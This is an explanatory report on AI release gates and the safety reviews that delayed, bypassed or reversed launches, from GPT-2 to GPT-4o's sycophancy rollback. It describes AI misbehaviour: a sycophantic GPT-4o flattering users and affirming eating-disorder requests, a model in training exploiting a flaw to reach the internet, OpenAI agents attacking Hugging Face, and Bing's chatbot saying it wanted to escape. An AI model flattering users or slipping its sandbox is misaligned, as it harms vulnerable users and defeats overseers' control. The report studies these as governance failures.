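# Safety reviews that stopped AI releases, and who had the power to stop them

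## What a launch gate is and what counts as a stopped release

A launch gate is a point at which a named person or body must approve an AI model or product before its developer releases it. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written such gates into their published rules. Since 2019, companies and governments have used launch gates, or powers like them, to hold back, delay, limit or withdraw products on safety grounds. A release veto is the authority to block, delay or reverse a release over the objection of the people who want it. A company can have a gate without giving its reviewers a veto, by requiring a safety review before every launch but letting the reviewers only advise.

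### From training to users

Most of the recent cases involve frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company trains such a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it, decides whether to release it, and then opens access gradually, though the order varies and the steps overlap.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use the model in their work. They may connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model may therefore already be in use inside the company by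 the time it reaches the release gate, where someone decides whether the public should have it.

Testers compare the model with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, to see whether it has reached a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also sufficiently minimise those risks during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, a 2026 model, was the first the company placed at Critical, because of its hacking ability.

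Outsiders may take part in this pre-deployment testing. They include private groups and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements on access and reporting with four private groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The article does not mention the four having a vote on releases.

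At OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend anything from approving deployment to further evaluation or stronger protections, OpenAI said when it revised the framework in 2025. A head of preparedness sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs restrictions, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

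An approved model doesn't have to go to everyone at once. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a rollout over time, with gaps that the developer uses to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. This works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run a copy. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

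### Four outcomes, and two things that do not count

When a safety review goes against a launch, the company may block the model, so that the public never gets it, or delay it until there are better safeguards or more evidence. It may also choose a restricted release, giving access only to selected users or blocking some capabilities, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from the general public. If the problem comes to light only after launch, the company may carry out a rollback, withdrawing the model, update or feature, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

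A blocked release becomes a delayed one if the model is later released. One model can go through several of these outcomes, so the date of any verdict matters.

Pausing training is different from stopping a release. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Nobody had refused to release a finished product. The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This is a gate on training, though OpenAI acknowledges that it can also slow later releases.

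This report also excludes delays caused by a model's poor performance or a lack of computing power to serve it. Motives are hard to establish from outside, since a company may cite caution to excuse a weak model, or cite ordinary technical work to avoid admitting a safety failure. The report therefore counts a delay only if the company or a public authority gave safety as a reason at the time and some evidence supports it.

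### Who stands behind the gate

A gate is self-policed when no one outside the company can compel or penalise its decisions. This is a weakness because the company can choose to loosen its own rule as well as tighten it. OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". It dropped that limit in April 2025, and safety experts were divided over the change, with some welcoming the clearer risk categories (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra came near the Critical threshold. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

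A gate is regulator-backed when a public body can order the stop or can penalise the company for ignoring its own gate. The second arrangement falls between company and government control, because the company decides whether to stop a release and an outside authority can enforce that decision. Parts of OpenAI's rules are now tied to the law in this way. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, sets out how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator enforcing only the legal minimum could not hold the company to those practices.

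### Five questions for every case

How much a gate is worth depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who could say no? The body that reviews a model may not be the one that can stop it.
2. On what evidence did they act? It might be a test result, an incident, a complaint or a forecast.
3. Could anyone overrule them?
4. What did the stop cost, in time, money or lost use? Safeguards that permit a release have a price as well: Constantin puts OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing overhead.
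5. Could outsiders verify the evidence and the decision?

Verification is difficult even for outsiders the company invites in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. A safety researcher said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that under the November agreements, only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

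The terms for publication are also mixed. According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers of the eventual report will therefore know that something is missing, but they will not be able to check the redacted material.

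### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs in readable prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the trained model, the dataset or the training code, because the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse.

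OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model instead. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

The February post promised only a further public discussion in six months. In May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for its approach. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the full sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The last version came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019). GPT-2 therefore counts as a nine-month delay that included a restricted release, because OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected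 research partners before releasing them to the public.

In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change its plan to release the full model. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched online forums and found people talking about misuse, but no working code and little technical skill.

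OpenAI's partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI treated the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

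The finding of no misuse is limited evidence because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, state-backed groups are hard to observe. The full model was also unavailable to the public while OpenAI was monitoring for misuse, so withholding it may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. The 774-million-parameter version provides better, though indirect, evidence. It had been public since August, readers found its output nearly as credible as the full model's, and OpenAI had seen no campaign built on it.

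Critics thought from the start that the danger was overstated. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious user to exploit directly. He compared the model to Photoshop, which does less damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. But he accepted that a short delay might be appropriate for some deceptive technologies if the developer committed to a release date. OpenAI ended up taking a similar approach but did not commit to a date.

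Other complaints concerned the presentation. The digital-rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. The Next Web linked the alarming headlines to an email that OpenAI had sent to selected journalists before the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that AI research cannot progress sustainably unless developers consider how people will misuse what they release.

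This case answers the five questions fairly clearly. Only OpenAI could stop the release. Its February post lists seven authors and mentions no committee or officer with a veto. The model-sharing agreement also required partners to submit each manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

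The evidence in February was mostly a forecast based on the model's fluency and on samples OpenAI had hand-picked. Outside research on actual misuse potential came later, and it influenced the decision to release the model more than the decision to withhold it.

No public authority could force OpenAI to release or withhold GPT-2, but other developers could make its refusal pointless. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One student in Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, recreated an open version. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, though it might set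 a useful precedent. The critics were right on this point, and OpenAI had partly conceded it in February.

The stop mainly hurt researchers. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures, since large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's results partly support his argument, because detectors trained on text from larger models did better at catching text from smaller ones. In May, the company had reduced the problem by publishing output from all four model sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of size and text-generation setting. But outsiders without the full model still could not retrain it to see how a determined abuser might evade detection. The stop cost OpenAI little, since it gave each version away and had no sales to lose.

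Outsiders could verify OpenAI's decision only in part. Four partner institutions studied the unreleased model under contracts that gave OpenAI final approval over publication, while everyone else had the smaller versions and the samples. Anyone could test the full GPT-2 from 5 November 2019, but only after OpenAI had made its decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who gets early access, so that auditors with access could report unflattering findings without fear of losing it.

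## GPT-4 in India: a launch that skipped OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI decided on its own to hold back GPT-2. By the time it had trained GPT-4, a far more capable language model, Microsoft had become one of its main investors and was building OpenAI's models into Microsoft products. The two companies had set up a joint board to review new models before launch. In 2022, according to later reports and testimony, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

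The same board is involved in a second dispute, over whether Sam Altman falsely told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had found a review unnecessary for a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Both episodes came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and they are easy to confuse.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, in its submission to the UK government's 2023 AI safety summit. The companies established the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough safety review before releases and did not want to wait for a law to require one. Together they defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in another company's product. The reviewers' job included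 finding out what the model could do.

This review process was more developed than anything OpenAI had for GPT-2, with a standing body, a written rule for when a review was required, and reviewers from more than one company. But it was self-policed, since it rested on an agreement between two business partners. The rule also left unclear whether a small test on live users counted as a "first release", and whether an updated version of a model needed its own review.

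Microsoft also told the UK government that the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. That can be true even if the India test went ahead without review, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 afterwards, before its wider launch. But a reader of the submission would have had no reason to suspect that some people had used the model before that review.

### What happened in India

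According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that a chatbot called "Sidney" was in public tests by November 2022 and was already misbehaving.

Few people outside India noticed the release there until Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot in February 2023. Fortune (2023) recounted that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Its president, Brad Smith, had said that researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the potential harms before the launch.

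The claim that Microsoft had bypassed a safety review became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing without adequate testing. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The company later commented again, and later evidence counts against its denial.

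In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of it, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without users there knowing. OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board.

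A month later Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a similar account in court. According to the news-summary site NeuronFeed, she testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it.

These accounts differ on which model was used. Microsoft's statement of February 2023 referred to earlier models, while The New Yorker and Campbell named GPT-4. Both could be right, since a testing programme that began in 2020 could have used several models by the end of 2022. The complaints from November 2022 are therefore poor evidence about GPT-4, because the users who reported a rude or unstable chatbot may have been talking to an older model. The case against Microsoft is that it skipped the review, whether or not the unreviewed model hurt anyone.

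Campbell made a similar point, testifying that the model did not present a large risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents because the technology was going to become more powerful. Her argument is sound but limited. A company learns little about whether its safety review works when everyone is already worried about a dangerous model, and more during a routine launch, when the review looks like a formality and a commercial partner is impatient.

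### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors was separate from the Deployment Safety Board. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could fire the chief executive. Windows Central reported that Altman did not tell them about the India test, although he had the opportunity.

If OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, some people at OpenAI must have known about it beforehand. Altman did not tell the people responsible for overseeing him.

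The India deployment was one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Senior employees, including the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the chief technology officer Mira Murati, had also complained about how Altman managed people. The directors publicly said they fired him because he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

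Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the firing at the trial (Fortune, 2026). McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's return. In a recorded deposition, she said that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed. She concluded, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business.

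### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Murati testified about a different launch in a video deposition played on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* shows that the name GPT-4 Turbo comes from The New Yorker, not from Murati's testimony. Jason Kwon headed OpenAI's legal department at the time. OpenAI launched that model itself, and the alleged fault was in what its chief executive said, whereas Microsoft went ahead with the GPT-4 launch in India.

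Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Murati's reported testimony supports only the second claim. She described a false statement about the review made while OpenAI was preparing the model for release, which does not establish that the model was released without one.

Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His opinion is useful as a standard for directors, but it is not evidence of what happened, because he assumed that Molo would prove the facts. He had also earned at least $300,000 from the case.

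Altman testified that he believed himself to be "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that when Molo asked about criticism from former colleagues, including Murati, Altman repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony. He acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive. In these answers, Altman defended his character but did not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers, or why.

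OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt by Musk, who owns the competing AI developer xAI, to sabotage a competitor. They also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Even if she is right, that has no bearing on whether anyone skipped a review. Murati has a competing interest too, since she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she was the person Altman was allegedly speaking to, and she gave her account under penalty of perjury.

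### What the trial decided

The trial settled neither dispute. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charitable purpose and enriched themselves. His side used the testimony about safety reviews to argue that the company had strayed from its mission and that Altman could not be trusted.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

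Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money, unrelated to launch reviews, also remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). OpenAI won the case without a court deciding whether it had followed its safety procedures. But the trial produced sworn testimony about a process the public had known mainly from company statements and leaks.

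### Nine days for GPT-4o

A company can also carry out a safety review but weaken it by allowing too little time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. People familiar with the situation told Fortune (2024) that staff had only nine days to test its safety before the launch. Reports that year said OpenAI had shortened its tests to meet a launch date.

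Responding to critics that summer, after several safety researchers had left, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson also welcomed rigorous debate. These general statements did not address whether nine days were enough.

Nine days might be enough to test a model that closely resembles one the testers already know, and the report of that schedule rests on unnamed sources. A tight schedule is only an inconvenience if the testers can postpone the launch when they find something they don't understand on the ninth day. Without that power, the model launches whatever they find, and the company can still truthfully say it tested the model.

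GPT-4o differs from the India test because nobody alleges that OpenAI released it without any review. But both cases raise the same doubt about whether reviewers could have stopped the launch.

### What the board was missing

A review board needs notice of every launch, including limited tests. The New Yorker's account implies that some people at OpenAI knew enough about the India launch to object, so a lack of information alone does not explain what happened. The more serious failure was that Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had bypassed a board meant to protect the company's mission.

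Notifying the board would not have been enough, because the board also lacked control over the technical step that released the model to users, which was the most important gap. Microsoft could connect GPT-4 to Bing without the board's approval, and OpenAI could advise against the test but its advice did not prevent it. A stronger arrangement would have kept the model locked until the board recorded its approval, for instance by requiring a key that neither company could issue alone. Microsoft's impatience would then have caused an argument between the companies rather than an unreviewed launch.

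The GPT-4 Turbo dispute points to a weakness that a lock would only partly fix. If a chief executive can exempt a launch from review by telling a colleague what the lawyers supposedly said, the review is optional in practice. It would be safer for the board to decide which launches are exempt and put each exemption in writing. Murati could then have looked up the answer instead of having to judge whether Altman was telling the truth.

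The board also needed a way to penalize anyone who bypassed it, and there is little sign that anyone was penalized for the India launch. Microsoft released its chatbot to the wider public a few months later, and in 2023 it increased its stake in OpenAI with a $10 billion investment. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power, so it was in a poor position to punish its partner. The directors eventually removed Altman, but over a much wider set of complaints, and he returned within days.

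Outsiders could do even less to stop the launch. They learned of the India test from a former employee, then from journalists, and finally from testimony at a trial about something else. OpenAI has since given a committee of its nonprofit board a formal veto over releases, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial. That veto could stop a launch like the one in India only if it also applied to a partner that could run the model on its own.

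## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

After GPT-4o's hurried launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the ChatGPT version within a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. In late April 2025, it withdrew one of them a few days after release because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which in a chatbot usually means flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

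OpenAI ran its usual tests on the update and is not known to have skipped a review this time. Some of its own reviewers had doubts, but the company launched the update anyway. It then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The software developer Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### Thursday to Tuesday

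OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman posted that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The company did little else to announce it because it expected users to notice only a subtle change.

Users noticed the change at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

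OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, as a quick patch that left the model unchanged. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid breaking anything else. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had the older version by late Tuesday, 29 April.

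The faulty version was therefore public for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How users' approval changed the model

OpenAI starts each update with a model already trained on a large body of text. It trains this model further on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the others.

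The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer frankly or with flattery. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while the signal from users gives them 3 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores 7.5 overall and the flattering one 5.4. If its share falls to 60%, the frank answer scores 6.0 and the flattering one 6.6, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though only the weights have changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

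OpenAI said in an early assessment that combining several changes may have made the model more flattering. It had tested the changes separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Research on other models supports part of this account. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned from text already deferred to claims in a prompt, but they rarely dropped their answers because the user objected. Every model with further training gave in to such objections. OpenAI changed that further training stage in April. The study did not test GPT-4o, and giving in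 to an objection is only one kind of sycophancy.

### What the reviewers saw

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, the only tests it described as able to block a launch. These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

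The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that several candidates reached this stage. One, known inside the company as HH, stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

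OpenAI should have given that result less weight. *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, a later Tom's Guide article, describes a Stanford study published in Science in March 2026. The study found that 11 AI models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. Its 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. If people like flattery, a trial that measures what they like will count it as an improvement. HH may have been popular partly because it flattered people.

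Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", said that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The Times describes a clearer warning than OpenAI does. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, managers had only a vague unease to weigh against good metrics, whereas the employees describe colleagues who had already identified the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test.

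OpenAI's launch review did not include a sycophancy evaluation. The company's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some experts disliked how it felt. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Waiting would have done little harm, since this was a routine update to a product that already worked, and OpenAI could have spent another week building a rough test for flattery. There were also reasons to launch. Testers get used to the old model, and a company that stopped every update someone found odd would release very few. OpenAI does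 not say how often such complaints had turned out to be right.

Neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who made that decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team could object, but there is no sign that it could veto a release.

### An older version that also flattered

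OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which left some of the flattery in place. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when people wrote to Altman and other leaders about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and HH was public too briefly to explain many of them. But they suggest that the problem extended beyond the five days in April, and that the rollback dealt mainly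 with its most visible part.

### Correcting a launch is different from stopping one

One could argue that the rollback shows OpenAI's safety process working, because the company noticed a fault, admitted it and removed it within days. Being able to withdraw a model quickly makes a developer safer, since no set of tests will catch everything, as OpenAI pointed out, and some problems appear only when large numbers of people use a product.

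But a launch review is supposed to catch problems before the public is exposed, and this one let the update through after reviewers had expressed doubts. The rollback is evidence of good monitoring and a willingness to reverse a decision, and also that the review reached the wrong decision. The same monitoring would not catch every fault so quickly. People share a ridiculous answer about a cereal cafe because it is funny, while someone whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging may not report it because they think the conversation is going well.

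Meta and Google had earlier withdrawn products after similar complaints. On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to help researchers find and write up knowledge. Scientists soon showed that it produced fluent nonsense, including citations to papers that did not exist. Meta took the demonstration down after three days and never restored it, but copies of the model remained available to researchers.

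In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, though it could still generate other images. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it in late August with a newer image model, starting with paying subscribers.

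The length of each withdrawal depended mostly on what the company could put in the product's place. OpenAI had an earlier version ready and restored it in a day. Google had to build a replacement, which took six months, and Meta gave up on its demonstration. A fast rollback is poor evidence of a careful review, since it may only mean that an older model was available. Public embarrassment was enough to make all three companies act without a regulator's order, unlike in the later dispute over the image tool of xAI's chatbot Grok.

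### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's main promise, in its account of 2 May 2025, addressed the mistake directly. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even on the strength of testers' impressions, and even when the user trial looked good. The company also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
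- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

OpenAI later began testing for sycophancy. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o, and the *GPT-5 system card*, the technical report published with the model, lists reduced sycophancy among the improvements. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on prompts likely to provoke flattery, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, which quotes these results, welcomes the change but warns that training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice.

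Outside researchers have also found improvement. A study involving City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

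In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its launch process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in only 50% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of those on other mental health problems. An updated model scored 97% and 92%. OpenAI had picked hard cases, so the low scores do not represent ordinary conversations, but they show how much a launch review can miss when it has no test for a problem.

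It is much harder to tell whether a bad result can now stop a launch. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the public would normally not learn about an update that was held back after failing its sycophancy test. Commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

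OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but after users protested, it let paying subscribers keep the old model. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the model still had OpenAI's highest score for sycophancy, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*. About 800,000 people, or 0.1% of customers, were still using it.

An October 2026 update is the best example of how OpenAI now handles a known behaviour problem. On 29 October, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI released it despite these errors and a fall in its score on the company's mental health test from 51.73 to 48.68.

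That does not strictly break OpenAI's promise, which was to consider such faults as grounds for blocking a launch and did not specify how bad they had to be. The new version also still made fewer factual errors than the model ChatGPT had used in August. OpenAI disclosed the decline, as it had said it would, though it showed the factual errors only in a chart without exact figures. Still, it launched the new version despite a measured increase in hallucination, which it had listed as a possible reason to block a launch.

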